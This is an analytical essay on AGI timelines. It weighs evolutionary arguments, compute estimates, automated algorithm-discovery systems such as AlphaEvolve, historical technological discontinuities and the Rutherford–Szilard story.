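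The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a different objection. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, and their technological ability was a by-product that hardly mattered until it suddenly became important. If evolution had selected for this ability all along, chimpanzees would probably have been much better at it, and the difference between them and humans would have been smaller. AI companies do select for useful abilities at every stage, so Christiano expects progress to be more continuous.

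This seems to me the most damaging reply, because it explains the gap without disputing any of the premises.

But this argument holds only to the extent that developers can train for the ability that matters. If general intelligence requires an ability that nobody measures or rewards, it could lag behind, as technological ability did in chimpanzees, and then improve abruptly once somebody starts to train for it.

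### How lucky evolution was

The evolution of human intelligence may not be a fair sample of how hard intelligence is to produce, though all these arguments treat it as one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), summarizing the problem, explains that everyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves will live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on one Earth-like planet in ten or one in 10^1,000. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

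*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes two possibilities that closely match the two sides of the debate about AI. In one, many simple methods for intelligence exist, and small improvements lead all the way from primitive nervous systems to human brains. In the other, workable methods are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and evolution needed extraordinary luck. In either case, observers would find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we cannot tell which possibility is true from the fact that we evolved alone.

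Other facts might show how easily intelligence evolves, depending on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. If we began by thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely, this assumption would lead us to consider easy evolution about 10^1,000 times as likely as hard evolution. Some people object that the assumption yields such confidence almost without evidence.

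The Self-Sampling Assumption, under which we reason as if we were a random sample from all observers, is more cautious. On this view, anything that intelligence requires would appear in our past however improbable it was, but anything it does not require still counts as ordinary evidence. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers. The fact that bats on Earth echolocate then multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis relative to the first by 100.

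Clever animals outside our own ancestry are evidence of the same kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, did too. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Apparently it was not very hard for animals like these to evolve from ones with simple nervous systems.

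Evolution may still have been lucky at an earlier or later stage. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the design of those neurons might have been a rare accident. An octopus's brain might work in a way that nobody could extend to human level, much as chess programs do not extend to other subjects. Human-level intelligence evolved only once, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following.

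The timing of evolution adds a little more. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on a planet that will probably stay habitable for only about another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this near-coincidence suggests intelligence usually takes far longer than a planet has, and so is rare. But the same reasoning limits how many improbable steps evolution could have needed. If there were n of them, one after another, then among planets that succeed at all,

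chance of finishing within a fraction f of the habitable time = f^n.

Intelligent life evolved on Earth after about 80 per cent of the planet's habitable period had passed. If this took seven improbable steps, only 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent, of the planets where it evolved would have reached it this early, and if it took hundreds, almost none would have. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one improbable step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, because two would have had to fall by chance within roughly the last thousandth of Earth's history.

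This counts heavily against a long series of lucky inventions on the way from apes to people, but not against a single one, which is all the breakthrough view requires. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary case for AI but don't destroy it. Even so, a step that was improbable for evolution may be easy for engineers, and vice versa.

### Two estimates of the computation

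Estimates of how much computation it takes to produce a mind also differ greatly depending on whether they are based on evolution or lifetime learning. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used both in a 2020 report on "biological anchors" to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model. She defined this as a model whose copies, all running together, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

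The lifetime estimate starts from the speed of the brain. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimating it, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so growing up takes

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

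This total is very uncertain. Carlsmith put the chance at up to 10 per cent that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second, which would make the total a million times larger.

Cotra estimated the computation used by evolution by adding up the activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm. This gave about 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 times the lifetime figure. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier started from the number of neurons in the world's insects and estimated that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to repeat evolution's computation in one year.

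| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime, before adjustment | 10^24 |
| One human lifetime, after Cotra's adjustments | about 10^28 |
| Google's language model PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Largest training runs of 2025, outside estimates | about 5 × 10^26 |
| Evolution since the first neurons | about 10^41 |

PaLM therefore used more computation than a human childhood, and the largest runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much. Yet PaLM was far from AGI. If the estimate of the brain's speed is about right, a lifetime's worth of compute is not enough to reach AGI with the methods of 2022, and either the brain learns more efficiently than models do or it starts with much of what they have to learn in training.

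Cotra thought the raw lifetime figure was far too low and multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because human products are usually much less efficient than natural ones. Further adjustments brought the middle of her range to about 10^28 FLOP. She still gave the lifetime estimate only 5 per cent of the weight and the evolutionary one 10 per cent. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, based on how much data neural networks need. One of her reasons was that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, and no company had built a machine that would transform the world, though many could have paid far more than that for one.

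Byrnes answers in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that companies cannot buy a training run for an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the inefficiency of human products twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a computer. He argues that if people understood the brain's method, they might need less computation than the brain seems to use. For instance, thirty neurons might work together to produce a regular rhythm that a programmer could produce with a sine function in one line of code.

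Cotra's and Byrnes's estimates are both consistent with the same evidence, because Cotra estimated how much compute the methods of 2020 would need and Byrnes estimated how much an unknown method might need. If Byrnes is right to assume that a compact, undiscovered method exists, the compute to run it has been available for years, as McCarthy believed. But the lifetime figure doesn't support that assumption, because it would be the same if children inherited most of their ability.

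The estimate of how much computation evolution used is an unreliable upper limit on the computation needed to build intelligent machines, though it is often treated as one. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, and if evolution was lucky, repeating it might take many planets' worth of attempts. The estimate could also be much too high, because evolution was a very inefficient way to produce intelligence. Much of its selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and it often selected against bigger brains because they use more energy and delay maturity. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. That range is too wide to tell whether a search modelled on evolution could ever be feasible.

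### Why engineers may not follow evolution's route

Byrnes thinks the comparison with evolution misleads people about how AGI will come about. In the scenario he rejects, people write a search procedure that designs an intelligent program, which can then think and learn without the procedure. The people would have little idea how the program worked, just as evolution produced the brain without any understanding of how it works.

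He prefers to compare the genome with the code engineers write, a human childhood with training, and an adult with the trained system. Engineers then take the place of evolution. People have usually imitated nature this way. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds but did not breed generations of flying machines. Researchers also wrote the well-known learning methods themselves and used automatic search mainly to adjust a few settings.

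Automatic search works best for programs that need little computing power to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It is less suited to learning methods, because their principles are fairly simple and a single test can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. Byrnes therefore expects people to invent the decisive method deliberately, and he thinks it could arrive as a sudden new paradigm. He argues that evolution took so long, despite the method's simplicity, because a good learning method also needs enough neurons, suitable rewards and a culture to learn from.

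Language models complicate Byrnes's argument. A model can often learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples without any change to its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training produced this ability without anyone programming it, much as evolution produced animals that learn. Byrnes acknowledges the example but doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI, because people keep revising what they know as they think, while GPT-3 could not store what it worked out.

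Cotra, by contrast, thought researchers were more likely to train a system to become a good learner than to write a good learning algorithm by hand, because hand-written training methods had been in use for decades without coming close to human efficiency. In that case, no one would need to discover the brain's method, and the ability to learn could improve gradually as training runs grew. But if Byrnes is right about the limits of this approach, larger training runs will not remove them, and researchers will need a new idea.

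## Whether the missing idea can be found by trial and error

Somebody might find the missing idea by accident, even if nobody can derive it from theory or from the brain. One argument for a breakthrough is that so many people and machines are trying new methods that one of them will eventually find the idea, almost regardless of how complex it is.

The argument assumes that a good enough program exists, that enough people and machines are looking for it, and that they will recognise it when they find it. The human brain makes the first assumption fairly safe, unless brains do something that no computer can. The other two are weaker. A search can easily take longer than the age of the universe if there are very many designs to try and the searchers learn little from each failure.

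### What partial success is worth

Suppose the idea amounts to 100 yes-or-no choices, or 100 bits, and only one combination works. Searchers who learn nothing from a failed design except that it failed may have to try all 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Now suppose the design divides into ten parts of 10 bits each, and a test shows when a part is right. Each part takes at most 2^10 = 1,024 tries, so the whole design takes at most 10,240.

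On computers that test 100 million designs a second, the longest possible searches would be:

| When the searchers get feedback | Most tries needed | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the whole design works | 2^100, about 10^30 | 400 trillion years |
| Also when the first half is right | 2 × 2^50, about 2 × 10^15 | 260 days |
| After each of ten parts | 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 | 0.0001 seconds |

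A single piece of feedback halfway through cuts the search from 400 trillion years to less than a year. A thousand times as many computers would only cut it to 400 billion years.

A search without partial feedback also gives no warning before it succeeds. After a billion billion failures, the next try is hardly more likely to work than the first was, and the searchers have nothing to show until they succeed. With feedback, success comes in steps, and each step leaves a partly working design that other people can see and perhaps use.

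Some parts are probably much harder than others. If nine parts took 5 bits each and the tenth took 55, the nine would need at most 288 tries altogether, while the tenth could take eleven years at the same speed. There would be quick progress, then perhaps a decade without any, then a sudden success. People who think that AI lacks one big idea believe, in effect, that the field has reached a part like the tenth.

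The example also assumes that each try takes almost no computation, but a learning method has to learn something before anyone can judge it. If every try took 10^24 FLOP, the rough estimate for a human lifetime, even 10,240 tries would take about 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times as much as the largest training runs of 2025. The blind search would take 10^54 FLOP, far more than the estimate for all of evolution. Searchers therefore have to rely on small, quick tests, and they may reject a method whose advantage appears only at a large scale.

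### Starting from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), an experiment at Google, tested how far a machine could get with very little human help. It represented a learning method as a short program, with one part to set up the memory, one to make predictions, and one to learn from the right answers. The programs could use 65 mathematical operations that people typically know by high school, and none from machine learning. The search began with a population of empty programs. It repeatedly picked a few at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

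Good programs were extremely rare, even for easy tasks. Only about one random program in 10^7 did better than the standard method at fitting a simple linear formula to data, and for another easy task the figure was one in 10^12. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. On data generated by small neural networks, random search found nothing, but evolution found both the network and backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each connection should change. However, for this experiment the researchers had allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the program's length to match a known solution, so they had supplied part of the answer.

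They then allowed programs of any length and a much longer list of operations. The programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs. The search ran 10,000 processes, each testing up to 10,000 programs a second. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a simple hand-designed network on pairs of objects not used in the search. On the original pictures, the best program was right 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for the network.

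In five days at top speed, this search could have tested about 4 × 10^13 programs, or roughly 2^45. It succeeded because small discoveries along the way raised a program's score. Real and colleagues credit these "stepping stones" for evolution's advantage over random search.

Researchers already knew nearly all the techniques they identified in the evolved programs. They could not explain one result. When the task involved ten kinds of object, 24 of 30 runs produced programs that set their learning speed from the average of their connection strengths, while none of 30 comparison runs did. Human choices also limited what the search could find. Programs handled one example at a time and could not contain loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

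AutoML-Zero shows that a search can find a learning method starting from almost nothing, if partial success improves a candidate's score. The method it found was decades old and far simpler than the methods researchers were using in 2020.

### A learning rule that no one wrote

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes thought it telling that, as far as he knew, no search had designed a state-of-the-art learning method from scratch. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (2025) comes close to doing so.

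DiscoRL is an update rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, such as points in a game. Such a rule determines how the program changes with experience, and experts normally write it as equations. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network as the rule instead. The network started with random connection strengths, so at first it changed the programs at random. Many programs, each playing its own game, learned with the same network. The researchers estimated how well the programs did, calculated which small adjustments to the network would improve their performance, made them and repeated the process. This search was far from blind, because the calculation gave a direction for every step.

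The players also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some of these turned out to predict large rewards, or how random the player's choices would soon be. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as value functions, which estimate future reward. DiscoRL suggests that a search can, at least in part.

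The researchers obtained the first version of the rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and used it unchanged to train players in two other collections of games. They then added those collections to the search to produce a second version, Disco103, and tried both versions on three further games. They report that the rule beat or was competitive with the best existing rules on several benchmarks, and that it improved as they added more games and more varied ones. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) also says the rule can match or surpass human-designed ones, but notes that nobody knew how it would perform alongside a teammate who was also learning.

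People still supplied the framework of reinforcement learning, the structure of the players and of the network, the games and their rewards, and the method for improving the network. The search also took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a smaller budget, puts the discovery of Disco57 at roughly 34.2 billion steps of play.

DiscoRL is more than a tuned version of an old rule, and it weakens Byrnes's claim that learning methods are a bad fit for automated design. But it is still a better rule within an existing paradigm. Oh and colleagues claim that it performs better, not that it gives machines a new kind of ability.

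### Searches guided by language models

AutoML-Zero changed programs at random, and most random changes make a program worse. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, uses language models to propose the changes (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). A person provides the problem, code that scores any solution, and a starting program, which can be crude. The system gives the language models earlier programs with their scores, and they suggest edits. It then runs the edited programs and stores the promising ones for the next round.

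The language models have learned from much of what people have written about programming and mathematics, so they propose fewer useless changes. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of suggestions from smaller models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. A thousandfold reduction corresponds to about 10 bits in the search example, though better models may not account for all of it, because the two systems differ in other ways.

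AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and one from 1969 by the mathematician Volker Strassen takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method that needed fewer, worked for ordinary numbers and also extended to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48.

It did so indirectly, by taking a standard program that searches for multiplication methods and improving it over 15 rounds of changes. Each version's score depended on the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number, so a version could score slightly higher than the last without setting a record. Many of the changes were familiar tricks, such as adding random noise and penalising large values. The multiplication method was new, but it saved one multiplication in 49 on a problem that people had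 already defined precisely.

The system's other successes were mostly of this kind. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time, often by a small margin. For example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, where the record had been 592. Google reports that AlphaEvolve sped up some of the code for training its Gemini models by 23 per cent, which shortened training by 1 per cent. The system took days to find this speedup, which would have taken engineers months. DeepMind has since applied AlphaEvolve to learning methods for games with hidden information. A third-party summary, *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, describes one of the finds as a novel variant of an existing family of methods.

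In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied more systematically how such searches make progress. They collected 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 16 problems in mathematics and programming, used a language model to classify the changes made to the programs, and checked a sample of its judgements by hand. The most common change was adjusting a number in the program. Changes to the program's structure were more likely to improve the score but much rarer. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of added lines were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted earlier.

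The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems and used a standard method to tune only the numbers in them, leaving their structure unchanged. In 13 of 15 cases, 24 tests were enough to match or beat the whole run's best score. In one case, tuning raised the score to 0.886, while the full search had reached only 0.521. So the later part of these searches mostly did what a simpler method could have done with an earlier program. This makes a rising score poor evidence that a search has found a new idea, although these runs lasted only 100 rounds each and longer ones might find more new structure.

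### Recognising success

All these searches depend on a score that a computer can calculate, and choosing the right score is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues concentrate on mathematics, computer science and engineering because a computer can usually score solutions in those fields, and they exclude problems that require experiments by hand.

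Trial and error guided by a score can also produce programs that do well only on the tests used for scoring. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from programming contests on hidden tests, which had not been used in the search. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, meaning that their programs' gains on the visible tests did not carry over to the hidden ones. On one problem, one system's rating on the hidden tests rose by 1,606 points, while another's fell by 1,610 even though its score on the visible tests had risen.

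The lack of a quick, reliable score for general intelligence is a serious problem for the stumbling-upon argument. A complete AGI would be easy to recognise, since it could do people's jobs. But a method based on half of the right idea might score no better than existing methods, or worse, and a search that keeps only high scorers would discard it. Evolution could proceed in small steps because a worm with a few hundred neurons already survives better than one with none. If partial ideas about learning are similarly useful, searchers will reach the complete idea gradually. Otherwise, search alone would be very slow, and people would have to notice an idea's promise before it worked.

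### AI systems as AI researchers

AI systems might be able to supply that kind of judgement too. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, describing its own Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, divides the work of building an advanced model into engineering and research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

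This is a large improvement in eleven months, though its size depends partly on how slow the original code was. But the task is ideal for trial and error, because Anthropic fixes the goal in advance and the model can time every version of the code and keep the fastest. A model could get an excellent result without discovering anything about how machines should learn.

Anthropic also tested judgement by showing models the record of a research session up to the point where the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The test used only moments when the researcher went wrong, which favours the model, so the result does not show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative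 because both models faced the same kind of test. But picking the next step in a project somebody else has chosen is far easier than seeing that a whole field needs a different approach.

Machines now discover improvements to training code and new learning rules within known families, but none of the experiments described here produced a new paradigm.

### Why "eventually" sets no date

A sceptic can accept that somebody will eventually stumble upon the idea but reply that we can't infer from this when it will happen. Suppose that searchers try 100 million designs a second in the first year, double their speed every year after that, and get no feedback on partial success. A 100-bit idea would then take up to about 48 years to find. Each additional bit adds a year, so an 80-bit idea would take up to about 28 years and a 130-bit idea up to about 78. No computing industry could keep doubling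 its speed for that long without hitting some limit, and no one knows how many bits the missing idea has or whether half of it would be useful.

Conceptual work is also hard to measure by the number of attempts. Researchers often spend years working out which question to ask, with no score to improve in the meantime. Most of the work in the century between Mendel's experiments and the discovery of DNA's structure was of this sort. A faster search would not necessarily have shortened that period, because for much of it nobody could have said what to search for.

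The multiplication problem shows how long people can be stuck on a perfectly clear question. Any mathematician since 1969 could have checked a 48-step method within minutes, yet none found one in 56 years. Then a machine search found one, with little warning. This gives some support to those who expect sudden discoveries, since machines may solve other long-standing problems in the same way. But success on this problem was easy to measure, which is mostly not true of the search for a better way of learning.

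## The record of sudden jumps in other technologies

AGI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check how often new ideas make it leap ahead of its trend. Other technologies, such as ships, bridges and bombs, have long records, and AI Impacts spent several years collecting such records to see how common large jumps are.

### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress. Some came from readers, who could earn a bounty for a good one, and some from searching Google Images for steep graphs, as the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. The researchers then looked for something they could measure in each case, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day, and set aside many suggestions for lack of data. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas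 of technology. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came.

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, and 39 of these were of at least a hundred. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one ten-year jump, and 15 had at least one hundred-year jump. Many of the jumps appeared in sparse or noisy data, where a new record can easily miss the trend by a century without meaning much. The researchers therefore also judged whether each jump was a clear break with the past, and called it robust if it was. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a hundred years:

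| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
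| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

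Some famous inventions are missing from the list of sudden jumps. Penicillin caused no visible sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug already worked, though it was horrible to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are too poor to be sure. The printing press mainly changed the growth rate of book production in Western Europe, which had been doubling every 104 years and afterwards doubled every 43.

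Several events on the list needed no new idea. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because Brunel thought a ship that large was a good idea. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, but the gun was inaccurate and fired a small payload. Grace (*Discontinuous progress in history*, 2020) suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

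The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends on the shape of the trend. The figure of 400 years is based on the assumption that ships had been growing by a steady amount or a steady percentage. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

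Jumps often began a period of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those fifteen, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres high, and about a century later the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres. Grace warns that this pattern was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a jump in AI should expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

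### Why nuclear weapons were so far ahead

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice as powerful, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That increase equals about eleven more doublings, or some 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

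Most of this jump came from physics. Chemical explosives rearrange the electrons of atoms, while nuclear weapons release energy from the nucleus, which typically stores about a hundred thousand times as much per kilogram. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) adds that designers could not start with a weak version and improve it, because a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, enough material packed closely enough for the reaction to sustain itself. Gwern objected in a comment that weak nuclear bombs are possible. The American Davy Crockett had the power of only about 10 tons of TNT, but it was small, and for its weight it was still far more powerful than any chemical explosive.

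The jump largely disappears if one measures explosive power per dollar instead of per unit of weight. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, excluding development costs. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough and leaves out the casings of ordinary bombs and the many planes needed to drop them, but nuclear bombs were not obviously a cheaper source of explosive power.

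Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guesses that progress is generally smoother on measures people care about more, because people search hard for improvements and many small ones exist. The wider investigation gives this some support. Its 16 trends in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. A jump on a narrow test of AI may therefore be weak evidence of how much useful work the system can do for its cost.

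### How steady progress produced a jump across the Atlantic

For about eighty years before the First World War, passenger liners competed to cross the Atlantic fastest, and their speed rose in small steps. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber. The flight took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this jump as equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

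Yet aeroplanes had not suddenly become fast. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. A liner could match that by 1909, so the aeroplane would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and an Atlantic crossing takes at least 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes kept getting faster while their range slowly increased, so the Atlantic speed record jumped in one day to reflect sixteen years of improvements.

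The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach a very high speed to travel far, so any missile able to cross the Atlantic had to be far faster than an aeroplane. Grace points out that someone tracking the speed and range of rockets could have predicted this jump. Self-driving cars could produce a similar jump, without any breakthrough, once they are safe enough to drive alone.

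### What the counts mean for AI

AI Impacts chose its trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in ordinary technologies. The ten events are also less varied than they appear, since four of them set records for crossing the Atlantic or sending something across it.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* describes an attempt at a fairer sample. A forecaster read about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 of them, or 24 per cent, had seen a big discontinuity. The forecaster guessed that about a third of the 12, or four of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. These are one person's quick judgements. Of the eight technologies that both projects covered, the forecaster suspected big jumps in seven, while AI Impacts had found big jumps in three.

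In AI Impacts' data, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but about 14 per cent of all progress came in such jumps. The yearly figure is low because many trends hardly moved for centuries. The 14 per cent figure is a better starting point for AGI, because AGI is a level of performance and this figure is a better guide to how often people first reached a given level by a jump. It is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for jumps.

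Even a huge leap in AI might not meet the group's standard, because the field moves so fast. A commenter on the forecaster's post, which followed the release of GPT-3 in 2020, imagined that the United States had secretly run an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would have cost about a trillion dollars, some ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. The commenter estimated that, at the rate training runs were then growing, the jump would equal slightly under four years of progress.

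Another commenter doubted that the charts show what matters. Large ships may have developed gradually in Europe, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. A government that doesn't follow AI research could be just as surprised by progress that specialists expected.

### From Rutherford's "moonshine" to a working reactor

A popular story about the limits of forecasting concerns nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the hope of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day. By his own account, he was crossing a street in London when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of these could split another nucleus, and so on.

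In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, describes how a great expert called something impossible and somebody worked out how to do it within a day. Russell concludes that we should not rely on experts who say AGI is far away, because one idea could make them wrong overnight.

Rutherford's reasoning was better than the story suggests. According to the physics blog Backreaction (2011), he was talking about firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator, which is a hopeless way to produce energy because nuclei repel protons and very few hit their target. Neutrons have no charge, so they enter nuclei easily. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but his argument did not apply to one that nobody had proposed. An expert who explains why language models can't reach AGI, or will take decades to do so, may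 be making the same kind of argument.

Szilard had only half of the solution, because he knew of no element that would behave as he needed. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and the devices it described would not have worked. He was missing fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into large pieces. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome caused fission in 1934 without realising it. The German chemist Otto Hahn identified it only in December 1938.

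According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission becoming public in January 1939. Only two people had thought of it in the previous six years. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Fermi still considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, and put it at 10 per cent when a colleague asked what he meant. He ran the first working reactor on 2 December 1942.

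Nine years and almost three months passed between Szilard's idea and the reactor, and nearly twelve years between the idea and the bomb. The bomb came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The story supports Russell's claim that nobody can forecast a decisive idea, but it does not show that a working device follows at once. The delay left time for warnings, and Szilard gave them for much of that period.

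An AI breakthrough might leave less time than the discovery of fission did. Much of the delay after 1939 came from industrial work. Ord estimates that the American programme employed a thousandth of the country's population at its peak, and that about 60 per cent of its budget went on separating one form of uranium from another. Nobody had built factories for this before fission was discovered. A better learning method might need no such construction, because the computers already exist.

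### Hanson and Yudkowsky on large and small innovations

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether machines smarter than humans would come from sudden breakthroughs or gradual improvement. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a few deep insights and build an AI that could improve itself, and that this one system could then outgrow the rest of the world.

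He compared this to Fermi's reactor, in which a small change made a huge difference. If each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, a burst of 1,000 neutrons will die out within a thousand rounds. If each leads to 1.01, the same burst will grow to about 21 million in that time. In his comparison, an AI would take off in the same way if each improvement it made led to slightly more than one further improvement. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that this is unrelated to the jump in the power of bombs, although people often confuse the two. A reactor can cross the threshold while its builders add material at a steady pace.

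Hanson replied that progress nearly always consists of many small innovations, which many people make in different places and then share or sell, so no single project would have enough of them to leave everyone else behind. He also thought that how much an AI system knew would matter more than its basic design. He was following Douglas Lenat, who had spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand.

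Robin Hanson estimated that the human population or economy doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers, about every thousand years under farming, and about every fifteen years since the rise of industry. He thought another such step could shorten the doubling time to weeks or months, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, as it had before.

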